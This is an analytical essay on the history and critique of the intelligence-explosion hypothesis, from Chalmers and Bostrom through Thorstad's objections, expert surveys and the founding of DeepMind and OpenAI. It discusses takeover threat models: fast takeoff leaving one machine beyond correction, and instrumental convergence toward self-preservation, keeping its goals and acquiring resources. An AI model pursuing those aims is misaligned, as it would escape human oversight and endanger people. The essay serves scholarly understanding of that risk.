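The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Chalmers's paper and later 26 commentaries on it by philosophers, AI researchers and others. By Chalmers's count, about four considered a singularity likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected the idea outright. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in any detail.

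Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Anyone who wonders how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if it fails to evolve almost everywhere else. Its success on Earth is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that engineers could repeat the process. Chalmers thought this worry and others about the complexity of evolution were serious enough that the case should rest mainly on the argument from brain simulation.

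Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter. IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade and culture was developing too, so people might reach AI++ levels anyway. Chalmers replied that three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, which might amount to AI+ but would fall far short of the gap between a human and a mouse. He also saw little reason to expect culture to close that gap within centuries.

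The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that a series of improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit, if each is much smaller than the one before. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out by requiring every step to be at least a fixed size. That is correct, but his argument then depends on whether machines can keep taking steps of that size. McDermott also doubted that any method can be extended forever. Chalmers said a single method would not have to last, since more intelligent systems would find new ones.

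Some commentators focused more on what kind of mind an AI might have than on how intelligent it would be. Shanahan, in *Satori Before Singularity*, argued that human thought has a built-in division between subject and object, which an AI without human biology might overcome. This resembles Vinge's idea of strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind than ours. Chalmers noted that Shanahan's superintelligence shared its author's philosophical sympathies, and joked that by the same reasoning it would certainly share Chalmers's.

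A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's argument in which a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is part of teaching, the superteacher could train even better ones, causing a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects to happen. Chalmers explained that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the human brain limits how much anyone can learn. The parody shows that an argument worded like Good's proves nothing until someone defends a proportionality thesis for the case in question.

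Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on that thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

Other philosophers began using Chalmers's terms. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci had complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk presenting the argument. Chalmers defined all three in the published paper, and a philosophy blog used them in its guide, *The Singularity: Overview and Framework* (2012).

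### Many hypotheses in one volume

In 2012, Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment*, edited by the computer scientist Amnon Eden and three others. The book grew out of sessions at European conferences on computing and philosophy in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010, where people from the Singularity Institute presented work alongside academics. The editors followed essays with short rebuttals by critics. Theodore Modis, for example, argued that a singularity could not happen, and Vinge and Kurzweil answered him in the same volume.

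The plural in the title was deliberate. For each version of the idea, the editors wanted a specified quantity, a claim that its growth would accelerate, and a claim that this would bring about a break in human history. The contributors' versions differed widely. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argued for machines a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as people. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) instead expected humans to improve themselves by rewriting their own genes, a biological route that Vinge had listed but most later writers had dropped.

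Putting these essays side by side gave critics specific claims to attack, but people still disagreed about which claim the word "singularity" referred to. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), which looks back on the debate, reports disagreement about causes, consequences and timing, and about whether the superintelligence would be a machine or an enhanced human. It also raises the possibility that the notion is incoherent.

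### A book that dropped the word

Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people had used it in too many confused senses and that it had acquired an almost religious air of technological utopia. Most of those meanings were irrelevant to his argument. He kept the term "intelligence explosion" and wrote mainly about superintelligence and how to control it.

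Chalmers had asked whether machines would go on improving, and Bostrom also asked how fast. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He described its speed with a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence requires. Chalmers's proportionality thesis had combined the two, but a smarter machine may be a better designer and still make little progress if the next improvement is much harder to find.

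Suppose a machine does all its own design work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by a fixed amount each year. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, intelligence can reach infinity by a particular date.

Bostrom used the last case in a worked example. Before the takeoff, a constant human effort doubles the system's intelligence every eighteen months. Since the same effort yields larger and larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. Then the machine starts to contribute, at first as much as the humans do, and later more as it becomes more intelligent. Counting its starting intelligence as 1, the time it needs to reach intelligence *I* is

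18 × log₂(2*I* / (1 + *I*)) months.

The system doubles in intelligence after 7.5 months instead of eighteen. After nearly eighteen months it is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and at eighteen months the formula gives infinity. Almost all of the growth comes at the end, so people watching would get little warning.

Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff much more likely than a slow one. In that case, a single project might get so far ahead that nobody could oppose it, and the future would depend on its machine's goals. He described the machine's likely motives with two theses he had published in 2012. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because staying in existence, keeping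 their final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and getting resources help achieve nearly any final goal.

The Singularity Institute had used the ideas of orthogonality and instrumental convergence for years, but Bostrom stated them separately so that critics could test each one. The orthogonality thesis is fairly modest because it concerns only which minds are possible, not whether the minds people build are likely to have dangerous goals. Like the institute's argument, Bostrom's case for danger also depends on good goals being hard to specify and takeoff being fast.

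Bostrom's book became a bestseller, and people who had avoided the word "singularity" took the book seriously. Its reception among AI researchers helped change Karnofsky's mind about the risk. Even *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a hostile paper, credits Bostrom with turning Good's idea into a formal account.

### Thorstad's objections to growth

The most thorough philosophical attack came about a decade later in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by David Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University. Thorstad noted that the hypothesis had influenced research institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley and had helped move charitable money from global health to preventing extinction. He accepted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a real quantity and that machines may approach the human level, which most earlier critics had disputed. He attacked the claim that machine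 intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

He argued that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs extraordinary evidence. Many things grow explosively for a while and then stop. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026, but as that year ends the population is a little over eight billion.

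Thorstad argued that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, and compared it to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. He argued that the growing difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it will affect machine researchers too. Hanson had made a similar point in 1998, but Thorstad could draw on later economic studies that measured the effect.

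He also argued that one slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot speed up, the whole computation runs only ten times faster. Improving AI hardware involves mining, building factories and generating power, and machines are unlikely to make all of these thousands of times faster overnight. Energy supplies and the size of atoms set further limits.

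Thorstad's last general objection was that more computing power adds surprisingly little intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains on the usual measures.

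Thorstad then argued that Chalmers and Bostrom had not met this burden of proof. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis was that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet the computer he designed was far beyond anything an average person would design. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He added that Chalmers confused intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to invent what he did. These are good objections, and Chalmers's example can't support a claim about dozens of generations of machines.

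Bostrom's worked example has a similar problem. It assumes that constant human effort produces steady progress, and infers from this that recalcitrance is falling. Bostrom thought these assumptions roughly fitted the history of Moore's Law, but the effort behind Moore's Law grew enormously, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising. Without falling recalcitrance, the formula no longer reaches infinity after eighteen months.

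### Replies to Thorstad

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, answered in *Rebooting the Singularity* that critics had focused on an unnecessarily strong version of the hypothesis. They also defended a weaker version, which they considered much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad had allowed for something like this when he conceded that diminishing returns might not stop research from going a short way beyond current knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, similarly rates the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems in ways that matter for safety.

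The objection from diminishing returns is weaker than it first appears, because harder problems slow progress only if their difficulty grows faster than the research effort, as the variations on Yudkowsky's arithmetic showed. Thorstad's examples show that difficulty grows, but they come from fields where the researchers were human and did not double in number or speed with every advance.

It also matters whether copies of an AI count as extra researchers. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assumed that doubling the computing power roughly doubles the research done. A commenter on their summary objected that AI copies are identical, while human researchers bring different ideas. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and specialise, whereas a company that keeps hiring ordinary engineers eventually has to accept weaker ones.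 The commenter thought that a few Avas would be very useful but that a company made up entirely of them would be a "groupthink factory".

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explained a more technical flaw in the argument from chess. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A machine whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving exponentially when measured by those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, so the chess evidence doesn't strongly support either side. Thorstad had also challenged his opponents to find a plausible measure that shows exponential growth. One candidate is the length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete, as estimated by the testing organisation METR. Ord observed that this length has grown at least exponentially,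 but warned that the tasks cover a fairly narrow range of skills.

Ord also showed that the limit a slow chip factory would put on Yudkowsky's doublings applies to self-improvement in general. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, say a day, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so intelligence cannot reach infinity by that date. This limit would rule out both Bostrom's eighteen-month curve and the four-year speed explosion. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a time. Ord thought one plausible course was that AI would shorten the rounds to their minimum length, after which intelligence would grow at a steady but very fast exponential rate and finally level off, perhaps well below the physical limits.

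Thorstad's point about bottlenecks holds up best. AI research needs researchers to design experiments and computers to run them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of computers, self-improvement stalls. Philosophers can't settle from first principles how far researchers can replace computers.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* adds that sixty years after Good wrote, no system had improved itself in a sustained and autonomous way. By August 2026, Ord could point to AI systems that helped write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. He called these minor examples of partial automation, but they weaken the argument from a lack of precedents.

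Chalmers's third premise is therefore still unproven if it means that machines will go as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. The weaker claim, that AI could speed up its own development considerably for a while, holds up much better against Thorstad's objections. Thorstad doubted that the weaker claim was enough to support Bostrom's conclusion, because a slower rise would give rival projects time to catch up and people time to react, and a less powerful machine would find it harder to take control. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson think the weaker version is nearly as dangerous. Whether they are right depends on how large a lead a machine would need before people could no longer correct it.

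## How AI researchers received the idea

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where artificial intelligence got its name, put runaway growth in machine intelligence into equations twenty-five years before Chalmers set out his premises. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) listed six milestones still to come. The first was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take anywhere from one to fifty years. Later ones included a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, one with roughly human ability in science and mathematics, and one with many times the capacity of all computer scientists together. He also reported that attempts at self-improvement had gone badly so far. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat could not get his program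 Eurisko to devise good heuristics for itself.

Solomonoff's growth model, which Sandberg later surveyed, has two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting machines, with the human community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the yearly spending on AI computers. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the first equation, spending adds artificial researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that humans alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the two gives

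d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Because of the square, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive *R*. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he still expected at least hundredfold growth. He guessed that a computer as powerful as a brain cost $10 million in 1985. After forty years of falling prices, ten thousand of them would cost $100 million, and in the model *c* would reach infinity about eleven years later, around 2036.

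He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and computers all arriving in one year. He wanted the machines to explain each new technology, and thought people would be foolish to use any they could not understand.

### The AGI community

Hans Moravec, whose estimates Vinge had used, shared this confidence in hardware. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland, worked instead on self-improvement. In 2003 he described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help it reach its goals. Such proofs are so hard to find that the design remained mostly theoretical.

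Researchers with these interests had no regular meeting until 2008, when Ben Goertzel and others started an annual conference on AGI. Sandberg's survey came out of a workshop at the 2010 meeting. Also in 2008, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*, which won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch.

Legg and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

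intelligence of agent *π* = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Every agent gets a score between 0 and 1. Hutter called the agent with the highest possible score AIXI, but no real computer can run it.

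In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) agreed with nearly all of Chalmers's analysis but asked what anyone would see during a singularity. He used Chalmers's distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion to argue that faster computing need not make anyone more intelligent.

If the minds are programs in a simulated world, and extra computing power speeds up both equally, the minds notice no change in themselves. They would see the outside world slow down if they could observe it. If their speed approaches infinity at a fixed date, they live through an endless future before that date. If the extra power instead adds inhabitants, the society may invent things faster, but no individual becomes more intelligent. A mind benefits from speed only when it runs faster than its surroundings, because it can then think longer about each observation.

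At first, people outside could record the simulated society and replay it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their equipment would be too slow to keep up. Hutter also expected the programs to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. He concluded that people might see an odd physical process and no longer connect it with intelligence. People would be in more danger if the programs kept turning new matter into computers, because they would have to compete with the programs for resources and could not flee forever.

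The conclusion that nobody would notice an intelligence explosion holds only if the society of machines has little contact with outsiders. If machines designed drugs or weapons for use in the outside world, people could compare the results with their own work. The safety debate is mostly about such machines.

Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper limit. On his own scale, no agent can score higher than AIXI, which seems to rule out unlimited growth. He compared this to chess, where perfect play exists and programs can only approach it. If a program's score is *I* and perfect play scores 1, a steady rise towards 1 does not look like an explosion. If the score is instead measured as 1/(1 − *I*), the same rise goes to infinity. Hutter thought the original scale was more natural for chess. He doubted that humans were already close to the upper limit of intelligence but could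 not rule it out.

### Scepticism from the mainstream

In June 2008, *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special issue on the singularity. According to the blog post *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), contributors included Vinge, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Douglas Hofstadter and Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's Law is named. Glenn Zorpette's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, compared hopes of uploading one's mind to the ancient wish to escape death. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong" at the top of his essay, *Singular Simplicity*.

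Zorpette's comparison applies better to Kurzweil's readers than to Good's argument, which includes no promise of immortality. Robin Hanson made an economic case in the issue. In his account, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. If superhuman machines caused another such jump, he thought the economy might double every month or even every week.

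AI researchers gave a more considered response through their main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. The panel included none of the researchers who had written most about an intelligence explosion. After months of discussion by email and telephone, it met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

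In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel's group on long-term concerns wanted researchers to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to turn attention to more immediate problems. Other members studied some of those problems, including privacy, criminal uses of AI, legal liability, and machines that display feelings they do not have.

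Horvitz and Selman gave almost no reasons for the panel's scepticism beyond the field's slow progress, which AI scientists found somewhat disappointing. The panel also agreed that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Safety researchers could therefore cite the report in support of their work, even though the panel thought their main worry unlikely. *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the report in 2012 as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, with a reply arguing that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more people would get involved anyway, mostly for happy reasons. In 2014 Horvitz launched a long-term successor to the panel, which he described in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

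### Walsh's six objections

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, later gave the kind of detailed argument that the panel had left out. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years. He doubted only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially to orders of magnitude beyond ours.

He began by adapting Vinge's example of the fast-thinking dog, which still could not play chess. That is true of a dog, but the usual argument starts with machines that already match human researchers, and many ordinary researchers working very fast could get a lot done.

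Walsh also saw no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. He argued that it is one part of a spectrum that runs up from the cockroach, and that Copernicus and Darwin had already taught people not to think themselves special. The best answer is that the human level matters because people currently do AI research, so machines that match them at it can join them or take over. Walsh objected to a related argument because it assumes people are clever enough to build such a machine, which was reasonable to doubt in 2016.

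He thought one of his strongest points was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving yourself. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but it had not made deep learning itself better, and people still had to do that by hand. Of his objections, this one has held up worst, because improving learning algorithms has turned out to be another task that machines can learn. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work.

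Walsh's argument from diminishing returns, which Hanson and McDermott had made before him, is still the most serious. He cited Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that understanding the mind would require ever more specialised knowledge. Chan and colleagues answer with a number, *r*, that compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the rising difficulty of research. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough for progress to accelerate. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, but these rest on limited historical data, and the calculation applies only once machines do all of the research and nothing else slows it down.

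Walsh's remaining two objections are that intelligence may have a ceiling, as the size of human social groups seems to, and that some problems grow harder so quickly that even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up. But Walsh admitted that humans may not be near any ceiling. Humans cannot solve such hard problems exactly either, and settle for approximate answers, so a machine would need only better approximations to outperform them. These limits may therefore stop an intelligence explosion eventually, but not necessarily near the human level.

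### What changed after 2014

*Intelligence Explosion* is a set of slides for a talk by Selman, co-chair of the AAAI panel, from about five years after the panel. He recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. By the time of the talk, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Deep learning had succeeded with ideas from the mid-1980s once engineers had several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman took this as evidence for Moravec's view that hardware had been the main obstacle, and noted that many researchers had given up on neural networks before deep learning succeeded.

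He cited engineering results and commercial investment as his reasons, but no new argument for an intelligence explosion. Researchers seem to have become more willing to consider old arguments because human-level AI looked closer.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, became the best-known advocate of safety research within mainstream AI. In a 2014 newspaper article written with Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, he repeated Good's argument and credited Vinge with the word "singularity". He later focused more on the problem of giving machines the right objectives, which matters however fast takeoff is. Selman summed up Russell's approach as "Friendly AI by design", borrowing Yudkowsky's term.

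In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter on research priorities. Thousands of people signed it, including Russell, Horvitz and many other leading AI researchers. The letter kept the idea that AI's effects could be enormous and that its builders must make sure it does what people want, but it did not mention the singularity or superintelligence, or give any date. A longer accompanying document covered jobs, law and software verification. It discussed the intelligence explosion only towards the end, where it quoted both the AAAI panel's scepticism and the panel's call for more research.

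In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included the worst outcome Vinge had described but not his explanation of how it would happen. Someone worried about people using AI to engineer viruses, for example, could sign it without believing that machines would ever improve themselves.

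### What surveys measured

The letters do not show how many researchers accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion, because they contained no question about it and nobody counted the people who declined to sign. Surveys are better evidence, though most people invited to take them did not respond.

| Survey | Sample | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two groups of conference attendees, Greek AI researchers, and 100 highly cited AI authors | 170 | 31% |
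| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two major machine learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions soon after that. The median answers were 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Among the highly cited authors surveyed, the medians were 5 and 50 per cent.

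The overall figures probably overrepresent believers, because 72 of the 170 respondents had attended AGI conferences. In their invitation, Müller and Bostrom urged people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile, but they also said Bostrom would use the results in *Superintelligence*, which may have put some sceptics off.

The later surveys drew on a broader group. For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted people who had recently published at machine learning conferences, most of whom had no special connection with AGI. The median estimate was a 10 per cent chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of human-level AI, and a 50 per cent chance within thirty years. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which repeated almost all the questions, the thirty-year figure rose to 60 per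 cent.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and her colleagues also asked a subset of participants about the argument for an intelligence explosion. According to this argument, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, they would speed up technology, including AI itself, and within five years this loop would make progress more than ten times faster. Of the 299 who answered, 29 per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and the rest thought it unlikely. About half of respondents had also given it at least an even chance in the earlier surveys. Mainstream researchers were therefore divided over the intelligence explosion, and many more of them took it seriously than one would expect from the AAAI panel's summary.

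The dates AI researchers predicted deserve less trust. In 2023, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But the forecast chance of fully automating every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116. Machines that are better than people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

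In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its panel of experts gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A critic pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that description at the end of 2030, not how likely it was to be true.

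The most detailed recent evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. But sixteen interviews included doubts about explosive growth, usually because of technical constraints such as computing power or data. Most participants had published on related topics or were recruited through personal connections, so these proportions don't describe the whole field.

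The interviews are more useful for explaining why researchers disagree. People at leading AI companies told Field and colleagues that they discussed self-improvement regularly and that their managers encouraged it. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised it in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups could be biased, because academics win respect by criticising and companies need to impress investors. People mocked the word "singularity", but one company researcher defended it for the same reason Vinge had chosen it. The researcher couldn't picture what would follow once somebody had built a machine that improved itself so quickly.

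### Self-improvement as a research topic

By 2026 researchers could work on recursive self-improvement without defending the singularity. On 26 April, ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, held a workshop on the subject in Rio de Janeiro. Schmidhuber was on the committee, Tencent and Meta sponsored it, and ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists 110 papers. The organisers wrote in the ICLR abstract that self-improvement was moving "from thought experiments to deployed AI systems", and that they wanted loops whose improvement is real and can be demonstrated.

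Much of this work is modest, such as agents that rewrite their own prompts or code and robots that adjust their controllers as they collect data. A program that improves its prompts may soon run out of improvements, and it may not be able to design a better successor. The workshop is good evidence that the mechanism has become respectable, but it reveals little about how many participants expect an explosion. Its organisers refused papers written by AI, whereas the organisers of *AutoResearch 2026*, a NeurIPS workshop due in December, planned a separate track for such papers and a trial of AI reviewers.

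The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues goes much further. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and two members of the old AAAI panel, Sheila McIlraith and Horvitz. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Some panel members had asked for this sort of definition in 2009, and people can check it against what happens.

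They kept Good's feedback loop and Vinge's fear that people might lose control and even go extinct. But they did not treat the event as inevitable or its consequences as unknowable, and they proposed ways for governments to slow it down, which Vinge had thought hopeless. They judged that the gains from automating AI research were not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

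## The founders and funders of the AI companies

Several founders of the leading AI companies took the idea seriously well before most AI researchers did. Many of them knew people in the singularity community, but attending a Summit or knowing Yudkowsky doesn't show that the idea changed anyone's plans. The idea clearly did change the plans of Shane Legg, one of the three founders of DeepMind.

### DeepMind

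Legg told TIME that he was working as a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Afterwards he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50 per cent, and more than twenty years later he hadn't changed his mind. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, where he wrote the thesis that won a prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. In 2002 he also came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence", which he and his former boss Ben Goertzel popularised. (The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it five years earlier.)

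In 2008 Legg had warned Yudkowsky that a team working on safety without a concrete design would finish after the first builders of AGI. The next year, as a researcher at University College London, Legg met Demis Hassabis, who wanted to build AGI. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game developer before he turned to neuroscience. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), he said he had wanted to work on AI since his teens, and mentioned science fiction, Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and biographies of Turing and the physicist Richard Feynman. His ambition therefore seems to be older than his contact with the singularity community. He would have done the same work in a university if the company had failed.

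Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, and got an investor from the singularity community. They first told British venture capitalists that they would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, which Hassabis recalls left people "quite confused". According to *Book Review*, millicosm's blog post on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg then took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Peter Thiel.

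Hassabis told Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), for the New York Times investigation *Ego, fear and money*, that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but quite different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). He and his venture capital firm put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), DeepMind's first major investment.

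Thiel was also the Singularity Institute's best-known donor, but his investment in DeepMind was probably not a bet on the singularity. Another review of Mallaby's book, *Book review*, reports that he was comfortable with DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else believed in it. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. If he had expected it to build a superintelligence, he would have had little reason to mind that other investors believed in it too.

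The sum was small, but it lasted until DeepMind's first result. The founders took no salary. For months they tried to train a program to play the Atari game Pong from the pixels on the screen, but it could not win a point. Hassabis began to wonder whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. The money was running out when the program first scored, and soon it was winning whole games.

Jaan Tallinn's investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Tallinn took no part in the first round, though people sometimes name him beside Thiel as one of the original backers.

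The idea had a more direct effect on another investor, Elon Musk. Around 2012 Musk told Hassabis over lunch at SpaceX, his rocket company, that he planned to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk had never thought of that danger and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

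### OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014, and Musk lost whatever influence his stake had given him. In July 2015, at his birthday party in California, he argued about AI with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Page said people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life.

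The first part of Page's view is close to that of Kurzweil, who was by then working at Google. The second part is closer to the forecast Moravec gave at the 1993 NASA symposium, in which machines competed and humans had retired. Both men at the party assumed that superhuman machines were coming and disagreed only about whether to welcome them.

A few weeks later Musk had dinner with several AI researchers and Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. They founded OpenAI at the end of the year. Metz and colleagues write that Musk did so because he was angry about losing DeepMind and convinced that Page was wrong.

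Both founders had also read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. Musk had already picked up the worry from Hassabis two years earlier, but the book gave both men a detailed argument they could recommend to others.

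In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Vinge had made the first of these points in 1993 to show that bans would fail, and Altman used it as a reason to start a laboratory.

### Anthropic

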